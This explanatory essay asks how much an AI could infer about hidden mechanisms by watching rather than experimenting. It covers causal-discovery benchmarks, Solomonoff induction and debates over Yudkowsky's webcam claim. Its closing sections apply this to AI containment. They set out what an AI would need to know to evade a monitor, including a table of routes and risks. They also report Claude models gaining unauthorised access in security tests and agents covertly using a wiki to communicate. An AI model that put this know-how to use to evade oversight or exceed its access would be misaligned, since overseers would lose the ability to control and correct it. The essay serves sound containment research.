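In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Their puzzles concern imaginary crystals, each with a resonance frequency and several other properties. Hidden equations, usually linear, determine how the properties affect one another and the frequency. The AI reads records of some crystals and is sometimes allowed to adjust the properties of another. It must then predict the frequency of a new crystal and identify which variables affect which. Its score for identifying these causal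 links is 1 if it finds every link and invents none.

On puzzles with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time from records alone, but scored only 0.47 for the links. When it used a mixture of records and its own experiments, it predicted the frequency correctly 80 per cent of the time and scored 0.80 for the links.

Missing information probably explains much of the low score for links. The frequency is a fixed linear function of the other five properties, so its formula has at most six unknown numbers, which six sufficiently varied records determine. But those records may not show which of the other five properties affect one another. Experiments supplied the missing information, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

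A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, levelled off much as GPT-4o had. These are its results from records alone on puzzles with four variables:

| Records | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 60% | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Score for causal links | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding three experiments to the first three records raised the score for links to 0.72, a larger gain than 21 additional records had produced. But GPT-5-mini also reasoned badly. On puzzles with six variables, its predictions fell from 30 per cent correct with 5 records to 14 per cent with 20, even though 20 records should be more than enough to determine the formula.

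Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it choose its own. On four-variable puzzles, its correct predictions rose from 48 to 90 per cent, but its score for links fell from 0.79 to 0.73. This is consistent with GPT-4o's trouble learning from its old queries. When the models chose their own experiments, they often stopped too soon. In failed attempts, they typically left about half the permitted experiments unused and settled on a theory that contradicted data they had already collected. Requiring GPT-5-mini to check its theory against its data before answering raised correct predictions from 48 to 60 per cent.

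### One set of orbits, two mechanisms

Planetary motion gives a clearer case of accurate prediction without the expected mechanism. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

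To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, researchers trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A separate program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

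A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model could not have inferred the size of the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two known forces from every test orbit in the additional training.

The network could predict these orbits without Newton's law. The simulated planets do not disturb one another, so each follows the same ellipse indefinitely. A network that extends ellipses can therefore make the same predictions as one that calculates forces, just as Mendel's rule and the coin rule give the same predictions for the offspring of hybrids. The two networks' predictions would differ if a passing star pulled a planet off course, but the data included no such event.

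Networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on the board game Othello also learned only part of the mechanism. The networks learned from lists of moves to predict a legal next move more than 99 per cent of the time. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. They had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training rewarded.

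In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The symbols didn't indicate which intervals were neighbours, and the network learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small errors to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own mistakes.

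They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and tested how well they could read forces and the shapes of ellipses from its internal activity:

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for ellipses | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

With two positions, the network represented forces, as Newton did, and with a hundred it represented ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before him. Both cases used the same kind of orbits, so an assumption built into the network decided which mechanism it learned. The network that represented ellipses predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked it over the one that represented forces.

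Liu and colleagues tried limiting the network to two positions because they already knew that, under Newton's law, two are enough to determine the next. An observer of an unfamiliar mechanism would not know which restriction to impose. The researchers also had to know what to look for inside the network, since a law never appeared in its output.

Language models trained on text about Newton's law of gravitation do not necessarily apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had all the information they needed, since the positions gave the distances and a single known force would have fixed the one constant in the formula, so the obstacle was weak inference.

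### Records that contain experiments

When a record already includes the results of experiments, a model's failure to find the mechanism is less likely to be due to missing information. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests language models on 1,300 problems with such records. Each involves a small system of on-off variables, all visible, that affect one another by logical rules. The model reads the results of several experiments and writes down the rules. A program then runs those rules to check whether they reproduce those results and the results of new experiments.

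GPT-5.4 reproduced every result in 34 per cent of problems when given the order in which the variables affected one another, and in 29 per cent without it. Two conventional search programs did so in 54 to 62 per cent.

| | Rules fit the experiments supplied | Rules also fit all the new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61–63% | 29–34% |
| Search programs | 90–99.6% | 54–62% |

These figures show both obstacles. The search programs nearly always found rules that fitted the data, but about four times in ten those rules failed on a new experiment. Several mechanisms fitted the same results, so the data lacked the information needed to tell them apart. GPT-5.4 often failed to find any rules that fitted the data, though such rules existed, so its inference was also weak.

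Batzoglou then added experiments to 100 of the systems until they ruled out every alternative mechanism found so far. After that, whenever a language model's rules fitted the supplied experiments, they also predicted all the new ones. The remaining difficulty was finding rules that fitted at all. The models had to answer without tools, and one that could write and run its own search program would probably do much better.

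In another test, the models received a set of rules that fitted the data. They had to write a different set that fitted equally well and name an experiment that would distinguish the two. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 96 per cent of cases when it knew the order of the variables and in 84 per cent when it did not. A capable AI can therefore sometimes work out which questions its data cannot answer and which experiment would answer them, although the instructions in this test stated that an alternative set of rules existed.

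Dividing a task into steps can improve a model's inference without adding any data. In a test called Corr2Cause, a model reads a description of which variables are correlated and which are independent, then must decide whether a causal claim follows. A claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the description, so the description always determines the answer. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, report that the model GLM-5.1 scored 34.2 out of 100 when it answered directly. The same model, given the same descriptions, scored 93.2 when an outside program divided the task into steps. The program prompted the model for several candidate graphs, then for answers to simple questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A, and combined the answers using Bayes' rule. Roy and Parbhoo call these questions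 interventions, but nobody changed anything in a real system.

They also present a theorem that ordinary training cannot teach a model to distinguish causal graphs with nearly identical descriptions. The proof covers only networks that behave approximately like a simpler, well-understood kind of predictor. One of the illustrations wrongly says that a chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C, are not Markov equivalent. On a larger test with up to 24 variables, their method did much better than trained models, but the correct answer was always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100 per cent.

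### Records that mislead

A record can also be biased, as when a watcher sees only the cases that survived. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on this and related problems in 14 versions of a game about designing drones. The AI decides how strongly to protect each of seven parts. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna sends out signals that help the enemy find the drone, so a weak antenna, which breaks more easily, is better. But the AI sees damage only on drones that return, and many of these have broken antennas, which makes stronger antennas look like a good idea.

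The AI can test up to 200 drones in as many as ten batches before it submits a final design, which is then tested on 1,000 drones in the game. The starting design has a survival rate of 49 per cent, and the best possible designs reach 78 to 85 per cent, depending on the scenario. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, averaged 68.0 per cent. AI judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions. More computation did not reliably improve survival. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8 per cent at its ordinary setting, 67.8 at a higher one and 65.4 at the highest.

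Some of the shortfall came from the biased records. When the researchers removed the bias, average survival rose from 63.8 to 72.5 per cent among models that could run experiments. Too little data may also have contributed. The researchers calculated the best designs from the true mechanism, but the AI had to estimate it from small batches. If a design's true survival rate is 70 per cent, a test of 20 drones has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between a good design and the best one. Such errors might explain why, in about a tenth of the antenna sessions, the AI tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a much stronger one.

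Weak inference, rather than bad luck with small batches, explains why the models so rarely considered that the survivors might be unrepresentative. An AI that suspected this could have checked by sending out one batch with weak antennas and another with strong ones.

Information about the design helped more than removing the bias. In some early trials, the test software accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario, which hinted at the trap. Survival was 18.5 points higher on average in trials where the AI's final report repeated the name than in trials run after the researchers fixed the leak. An owner should be at least as careful about what labels and file names reveal as about what a camera can see.

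### Where AI has learned a great deal without experimenting

AI systems can also infer a fact from passive data when no single source states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on separate statements of the distance between an unnamed city and various known ones. No statement identified the city, but the model could name it as Paris. Vafa and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models can infer hidden facts from scattered training data and use them in new tasks.

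The model had the information it needed in this case, because it already had the other cities' locations and a few distances are enough to fix a point on a map. An owner therefore gains little by dividing a secret among several documents if an AI could read them all. If one web page gives the cold store's delivery times and another gives the inspectors' travel expenses, an AI might work out when past inspections took place.

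In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found that an AI can learn how to experiment by watching. They trained AI agents to imitate an expert who experimented on a system before using it. The agents could then discover causal links that had never appeared in their training data, but only by experimenting on new systems themselves. Similarly, an AI could learn how to test locks by watching films of locksmiths, but it would have to test the store's own lock to learn anything specific to that lock.

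Work on video games shows how much AI can do when it has the mechanism itself. By October 2026, the news site 404 Media reported, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, a task that used to take teams of volunteers years. The AI had the whole program, which contained all the information that determined the game's behaviour. According to the technology site TechSpot, the work suits AI agents because they can check their results automatically against the original. An AI watching through the camera lacks both advantages, which it would have with the store's alarm unit on a bench.

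## The claim that a superintelligence could work out a defence by watching

The models in those experiments left a good deal of information in their records unused, and a superintelligence presumably would not. Nobody can yet test how much further it would get, so people argue about it from theory and thought experiments. Much of the argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

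### The story and the webcam

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star every second, each becoming 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Read as ones and zeros, the changes form a message of 4,194,304 bits that takes about a month and a half to arrive. The message forms a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, people are left with two theories, that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is a pattern whose cells change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits the first theory, if the objects have moved slightly, and refutes the second. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as people expect.

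Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory information efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence using Bayes' rule and watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be directly considering the theory as a hypothesis, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

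Yudkowsky accepts three limits on what an observer can learn. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. A redundant message conveys no more than a compressed copy of it would. And a bit gives no information about a quantity if the two have zero correlation across the worlds the observer thinks probable. "Correlation" here has to mean any statistical dependence, since two variables can have zero correlation in the usual sense and still carry information about each other. On that reading, the third limit prevents an observer from telling equivalent mechanisms apart.

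The story is aimed at people who hear that information has a bound and assume that the bound is small. Yudkowsky remarks that a supernova's power output has a bound too. His complaint is fair, because a single webcam frame can hold millions of bits and a random six-digit code holds only about 20. The owner of the cold store therefore can't count on the camera supplying too little data. The code is safe only if the data are about other things, and even a small detail can reveal something about it. If wear on the keypad shows that the code uses six particular digits, once each, only 720 orders remain, and the watcher needs fewer than 10 more bits to identify the code.

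By watching, the people in the story work out physics and, much later, a theory of the aliens' psychology. They escape only after the aliens, who want to be understood, explain how to signal back. By then the people have been thinking about the messages for about a million years, so a lack of thought was not what had held them back. They then talk the aliens into giving them internet access, figure out the network's protocols, read the aliens' physics papers and persuade an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by post.

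They had also become fairly sure that their universe was a simulation on an alien computer, but they decided not to probe it for bugs in case they shut themselves down. So even in Yudkowsky's story, a civilisation of geniuses knows roughly what kind of system contains it but not where the bugs are, and finding them would take experiments it considers too risky.

### The best possible predictor

Yudkowsky's standard for what anyone could extract from data is *Solomonoff induction*, a general method for predicting the next bit of any sequence. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, devised it in the early 1960s. The method considers every possible computer program and keeps those whose output begins with the record x. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), and the total weight is

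M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all the programs that remain, leaving out any with surplus bits at the end. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) divided by M(x0) + M(x1).

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's method as a combination of two old maxims. Epicurus advised people to keep every theory that fits the data, and William of Ockham is famous for preferring simple ones. The method treats theories as programs and keeps every one that fits, but each extra bit in a program halves its weight.

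The method comes with a remarkable guarantee. Suppose that some program of K bits prints the whole sequence. That program always remains, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K), however long the record grows. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that actually came. Their product can't fall below 2^(−K) either. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − p is never more than −ln p, gives

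(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … ≤ K ln 2

For a program of 1,000 bits, the predictor's errors total at most 693 over all time. Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences that involve chance, 14 years after the original paper, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. No machine can carry out the method exactly, because M is not computable, but the method is a useful ideal to compare real reasoners with.

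The guarantee covers errors in predicting the record, but not errors about the mechanism behind it. Suppose two programs both print everything the camera has seen at the cold store, where the air has never been warmer than −15 °C. One describes a store with no alarm, and the other a store with a hidden alarm that trips at −8 °C. If the first program is 10 bits shorter, it has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. As long as the air stays below −8 °C, every new frame fits both programs equally well, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1, whichever program is right.

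Even if there is an alarm, the ideal predictor therefore assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to there being none. This adds nothing to its error until the air warms. When the alarm rings, the predictor makes an error of almost exactly 1, which is small compared with K ln 2. The mistake matters more to a thief. In the earlier example, where a theft gains 1 but an alarm loses 20, stealing is worthwhile whenever the probability of an alarm is below 1 in 21. The predictor puts it at 1 in 1,025, so a thief who trusted the predictor would go ahead and set off the alarm.

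If the longer program describes a law of nature, the data soon outweigh a preference of this size. Suppose the law acts in every frame, and the longer program makes each frame twice as probable as the shorter program does. Ten frames bring the odds level, and twenty make them 1,024 to 1 in favour of the longer program. A silent alarm affects no frames, so the odds stay where the prior set them. This is awkward because the program lengths, and therefore the odds, depend partly on the programming language. The *Treatise* notes that for any string, however complicated, there is a universal computer on which it has a very short program, and that nobody has a rigorous definition of a "natural" computer that would exclude such cases.

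*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* also gives a bound on the errors still to come. Apart from small terms, the bound is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the mechanism, given the record so far. Suppose a film repeats one picture that takes a million bits to describe. At the outset, the bound is about 693,000. After one showing it drops to almost nothing, because a short program can copy the picture from the record. A random code that nobody has entered on camera still takes about 20 bits to describe after a year of watching, the same as at the start.

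A camera also records clouds and traffic, which can make K enormous even if the part that interests the watcher is simple. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) studied how well the method predicts only some of the bits. In some sequences, every second bit repeats the one before, and the errors on those bits shrink toward zero but still add up to infinity. No program can generate such sequences. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also proved that a simple yes-or-no rule remains fairly easy to learn among complicated inputs, by a measure that gives small errors less weight. An ideal watcher could therefore learn a simple rule that is visible in the record, such as when the status light comes on, even if the rest of the picture is complicated.

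Watching can also change how likely an observer thinks something is, even when no amount of watching could settle the question. Suppose that the camera shows an expensive lock, and that owners of expensive locks usually fit hidden alarms. Seeing the lock makes an alarm more probable, because the observer can rule out stores with cheap locks. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) notes that a Bayesian can learn something about an unidentifiable quantity, although some uncertainty generally remains even with infinite data unless the prior removes it. But once the observer knows what lock the store has, further watching doesn't change the odds of an alarm. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that once an observer knows the identifiable part of a model, the data add nothing about the rest.

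### Apples and wind

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is a reply to the webcam passage. Titotal takes the passage to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after seeing three frames of an apple, with no other information, and would think general relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass.

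According to Newton, all masses attract one another, but two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other. If they weigh 0.1 kg each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is two to three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. With no other forces, each apple would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre toward the other in ten seconds, or about a millionth of a pixel if one pixel covers a millimetre. The article's figure for this distance is about ten times smaller because of a mistake in converting the force into an acceleration.

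A very large number of films might not help either. Two nearby apples can change the airflow around them so that it pushes them together, and a watcher who doesn't know what wind is could not separate this push from gravity.

The apple's fall is easy to see, but it fits too many theories. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's law explains the fall only if the watcher assumes an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple and millions of times farther away than anything in the picture. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance, a ball of about 160 kg and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Astronomers confirmed general relativity from tiny effects on Mercury's orbit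 and on starlight passing the sun, neither of which is visible in a film of an apple.

The article ends by revealing that its pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, drawn by software that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

Much of this criticism applies to a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, since he wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. titotal admits that other readings are possible, but answers that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames yield knowledge somebody could use. In physics, this doesn't fully refute the weaker claim, because having the right theory on a short list is very useful when later data can pick it out. With the keypad, the weaker claim is true but almost useless. Anyone can list all million possible codes, and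 no later footage will identify the right one if nobody enters it on camera.

### Why laws are easier to find than settings

The history of physics does give Yudkowsky some support by showing that a great deal can follow from a little data. Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, recalls that Newton's law of gravitation rested on "very scanty observations" and that Newton could verify it only to about 4 per cent. It later proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a per cent.

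Wigner also explains why such discoveries are possible. Two rocks dropped at the same time from the same height land together, and this was as true in Galileo's Pisa as it is anywhere today. Almost all other conditions, such as who drops them or whether it is raining, are irrelevant. An observer can therefore learn the rule anywhere, from almost any pair of heavy objects, and apply it to all the others. The code for the cold store, however, works at only one door, and only until the owner changes it.

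No one could calculate the code from the laws of physics either. Wigner points out that these laws are conditional. Mechanics gives the accelerations of bodies whose positions and velocities are known, but it doesn't determine which bodies exist or where they are. A superintelligence with a complete physics could work out how fast heat leaks through a given wall, but it would need another source to learn where this owner set the alarm.

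In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) similarly contrasts the air of "necessity" of natural phenomena with the air of "contingency" of designed things, which might have been quite different if people had wanted something else. He adds that the behaviour of a perfectly adapted actor reveals what its surroundings demand and nothing about its own make-up. If a store is always at −20 °C, a watcher can learn what temperature the medicines need, but not what sort of machine cools them. The watcher begins to learn about the machine when it fails to adapt, for example if the store warms to −18 °C on the hottest day of the year because the compressor has reached its limit.

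An owner can increase this contingency on purpose, whereas nobody set the strength of gravity to make it hard to work out. The owner can choose a setting at random, hide the alarm and make sure that it does nothing visible until an intruder arrives.

A defence can still be inferred by watching even if it is man-made, though. The Lorenz cipher machine was a secret design, but its wheels affected every transmission, and British codebreakers inferred its structure much as they might have inferred a law of nature. Much of an ordinary defence also resembles a law of nature in that it works the same way in many places. Compressors obey thermodynamics, thousands of stores use the same few locks, and guards everywhere get tired toward morning. A superintelligence could learn all this elsewhere and use it to interpret what the camera shows.

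*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to the webcam passage, argues that intelligence consists largely of such reusable knowledge, which a system has to build up step by step. It describes a superintelligence that knew nothing about the world as a mathematical impossibility. If so, the real adversary knows more than the one with three frames of an apple, and the owner should worry most about whatever the store has in common with other stores. The article's example of a fact that cannot be inferred is one unrelated to the facts already known. Learning that somebody's first sibling is male and the second female won't tell you the sex of the third, however intelligent you are, though the family's photographs might.

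### Chaos limits forecasts

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos also limits what any intelligence can predict. In a *chaotic* system, uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from local historical averages. Better measurements delay this failure only a little, and no intelligence could prevent it, because no measurement is perfectly precise. The statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable, much as a watcher can estimate how often inspectors come without knowing when they will come next.

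Chaos limits forecasting, which is a different matter from identifiability, as a simple chaotic rule shows:

x(t+1) = r x(t) (1 − x(t)), with r = 4

An error in x roughly doubles at every step. An observer who knows x to one part in a million therefore loses track of it after about 20 steps, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only 10 steps. Yet an observer who knows the form of the rule can find r from two successive readings, by dividing the second by x(1 − x), where x is the first. The observer can therefore identify the mechanism without being able to predict the distant future. The silent alarm is the opposite case, since nobody can infer the setting even though anyone can forecast another quiet day.

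Chaos can even help an observer identify a mechanism. In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) studied whether a perfect record of one run of a system fits only one law of motion within a very broad class of smooth functions. They proved that it does for the Lorenz system, a set of chaotic equations unrelated to the cipher machine of the same name, because the motion covers so much of the space of possible states.

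A system that conserves a quantity such as energy stays within a smaller set of states. Other laws can match the true one in those states and differ elsewhere, so an observer can't identify the true law from the record without already knowing something about it. The simulated planets whose positions a network predicted without Newton's law are systems of this kind. Shumaylov and colleagues add that a system at rest provides no information about its law of motion. A store held tightly at −20 °C is close to being at rest.

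Chaos is more relevant to the later part of Yudkowsky's story, in which people persuade the aliens to help them. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. This protection seems weak once the superintelligence gets replies, because it can then adjust to each reply without having to predict the person's behaviour far ahead.

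### Waiting for experiments

If watching is not enough, a superintelligence has to experiment, and experiments take time. Soares and Yudkowsky accept, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It*, that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results (*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*). If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts it to 1.2 hours rather than 18 minutes, because the other hour is unchanged. But they expect the need for experiments to hold an AI back much less than people suppose.

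Supporters of this claim argue that existing data often contain the answer already. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured before Einstein proposed the theory. Careful thinkers could therefore accept it without waiting for Eddington and Dyson to photograph the stars around the eclipsed sun in 1919. This works for gravity because gravity was acting on Mercury before anyone had the right theory. But an alarm that has never tripped leaves no such trace in old footage of a store. Old data about the owner could still reveal the defence. An invoice from an alarm company would show that there is an alarm, and footage of the owner entering the same code on a yard gate would reveal the code.

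Soares and Yudkowsky also expect an AI to find faster tests, run many less reliable ones in parallel, and build devices that speed up experiments. Clocks on satellites, for example, can test general relativity in less than a day. These are good reasons to doubt that science would delay a superintelligence for long, but they don't support the claim about watching, because they concern an AI that can act. Parallel tests also need many copies of the thing being tested. A thousand laboratories can share the work of testing relativity, because any good clock will do, but this owner's code is on only one keypad, which locks after five wrong entries. If the owner had used the same code at a thousand stores, an intruder could make 5,000 attempts before the last keypad locked.

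If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI could sometimes skip the tests by building a device that works if any of its ten best guesses is true. The website's example is the first GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't. Those two settings covered the serious possibilities, and the wrong one did no harm. But ten guesses at a random six-digit code cover only 0.001% of the possibilities, and each wrong guess may alert the owner. The approach is far more dangerous to a defence when only a few designs are plausible, or when a plan can avoid the unknown part altogether. For example, a thief who doesn't know an alarm's temperature setting could keep the air too cool to trip it at any likely setting.

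## What the limits mean for containment and for evading monitors

The AI in the cold store example watches from across the road, but in the cases that worry AI developers, the AI is already inside the defended system, running on the developer's computers and working for its staff. *Containment* means limiting such an AI's channels to the outside world and its power to act there. A *monitor* is a person or program that watches what the AI does and can raise an alarm or stop it. The limits on passive observation protect containment and monitors only to the extent that the AI just watches, and an AI in this position usually does more than that.

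### Is a contained AI a passive observer?

An AI that answers questions affects its surroundings with every answer, because people and programs take its answers as input. Suppose the AI now works in the cold store's office, where it writes a daily report that a program screens before the owner reads it. If the program sends some reports back, the AI can compare them with the ones that went through. If the program alerts only the owner, the AI's record will be the same whether or not anyone screens its reports, even after years of writing them. An output works as an experiment only if the AI sees what follows, so the owner can make the AI more passive by controlling what comes back to it.

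Developers can reveal more about a monitor to a model than they intend. If they train the model on the monitor's verdicts, rewarding outputs that pass and penalising the rest, the training process serves as a series of experiments on the monitor. It shifts the model towards outputs that pass, whether or not the model ever reasons about the monitor.

A model also learns about its surroundings from its training text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to that summer, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of them, including reviews after the fact, measures that block actions outright, and important limitations. Later models may well train on it. Such documents narrow down the possible mechanisms but seldom give the current settings, and what a model reads about its surroundings can be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity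 incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the connection was real.

A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and copies that pool their records run short of data much less often. A thousand copies watching the same kind of monitor collect a thousand quiet days' worth of records in one day. If the monitor's settings differ from place to place, pooling may also make it possible to separate quantities that no single copy could, as the change of gain did for the compressor. Pooling doesn't help with mechanisms that would look the same to every copy.

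The copies also need a way to communicate, and they sometimes find one that nobody planned. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. Those agents weren't studying a defence, but an owner who assumes that copies can't share what they learn should check.

Incidents and updates can serve as natural experiments. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which happened in January and was found in August in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to a second stage, and found nothing else as serious. A human or AI who reads this account learns roughly how many transcripts such a search can cover, that the first search missed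 something, and that a response may come seven months late. That possible delay makes it hard to conclude anything from the absence of an immediate response.

An observer who has records from before and after a monitor is updated can learn from the update by comparing them. A model that keeps no memory between sessions has no earlier record to compare, unless its developer has trained it on one.

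### Older proposals for containment

Computer scientists worked on containing untrusted programs long before capable AI existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a supplier's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the supplier. Lampson wanted rules that would work for any program, so they could not depend on the program lacking ability or knowledge.

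The program must keep no memory from one use to the next, and any other program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. That leaves channels with a legitimate purpose, such as the bill for the service, and *covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Lampson proposes letting the customer determine what goes into both kinds of channel. For example, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, so the program cannot influence it. Enforcing this on covert channels may mean slowing the program down. A customer who can tolerate a small leak can cap the channel's capacity instead, which adds less overhead.

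These rules hold even against a program that knows all about them. A channel that can carry only 10 bits carries no more than that, however clever the sender. The hard part is finding every channel, and Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to do that in a system of even moderate complexity. The rules also restrict only what gets out, so the program remains free to learn whatever it can about the customer's system from inside.

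Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), considered an *oracle*, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They assumed it might be far more intelligent than its keepers and could influence them through its answers, so isolating the hardware would not be enough. They concluded an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

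Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also discusses restricting what an AI can find out. It warns that even an AI without any database might infer a good deal from its own source code and circuits, because they reflect its makers' choices. Such an AI has the mechanism itself rather than only observations of it. The warning is fair for anything the makers decided before they built the AI, but it doesn't extend to a setting that somebody picks at random afterwards. Bostrom also describes tripwires, which are tests that lead to a shutdown if they reveal signs of danger and may be run without the AI's knowledge. Unlike Lampson's rules, a tripwire that the AI could avoid if it knew about it depends partly on the AI's ignorance.

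### What an AI would have to know to evade a monitor

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what an adversary knows, wants and can do. Threat models for AI often include the assumption that the AI evades its monitor, which can combine several assumptions about what the AI knows. The table lists these separately, for a monitor that gives no sign when it finds nothing wrong.

| What the AI must know | From watching | From documents | From testing | From possessing the monitor | What testing risks |
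|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | Only if it sometimes reacts visibly | Often, because developers announce that they monitor | Yes, if it reacts visibly; no reaction proves little | Yes | A test that reveals the monitor is one that the monitor has caught |
| What it covers | Only where the AI has seen it react | In outline | Only for the activities tested | Yes, but not what other monitors cover | A new chance of detection with each activity |
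| Where its threshold lies | A limit on one side | Perhaps the usual setting | Yes, if reactions are visible and the threshold stays put | Yes, until the owner changes it | Setting it off, after which the owner may move it |
| How often it samples | The average rate, if the checks are visible | Perhaps the general policy | The average rate, after many tests | The rate, but not the result of draws still to come | A risk that adds up with every test |
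| What the response will be | Past responses only | The written plan | The response to that one test | The automatic part, but not what people will decide | The response itself, which may be a shutdown or retraining |

An AI that has the monitor's mechanism can learn most of what the table lists, and it may have the mechanism without breaking in anywhere. A developer who asks a model to write or repair the monitoring software gives it the mechanism. If the monitor is another copy of the same model, the AI already has much of the mechanism.

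An AI that doesn't possess the system may find even a modest fact hard to learn. Suppose a monitor examines 5 per cent of an AI's sessions, chosen at random, doesn't reveal which, and always recognises misconduct in the sessions it examines. While the AI behaves well, its record is the same whether the rate is 5 per cent or 50. To learn the rate, it would have to misbehave and see whether anything happened. By the rule of three, it would need to misbehave in about 300 sessions without a reaction to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. At the true rate of 5 per cent, the chance of going unnoticed in all 300 is 0.95^300, or about 1 in 5 million. If the owner sometimes searches old records, misconduct that drew no reaction could still be noticed later.

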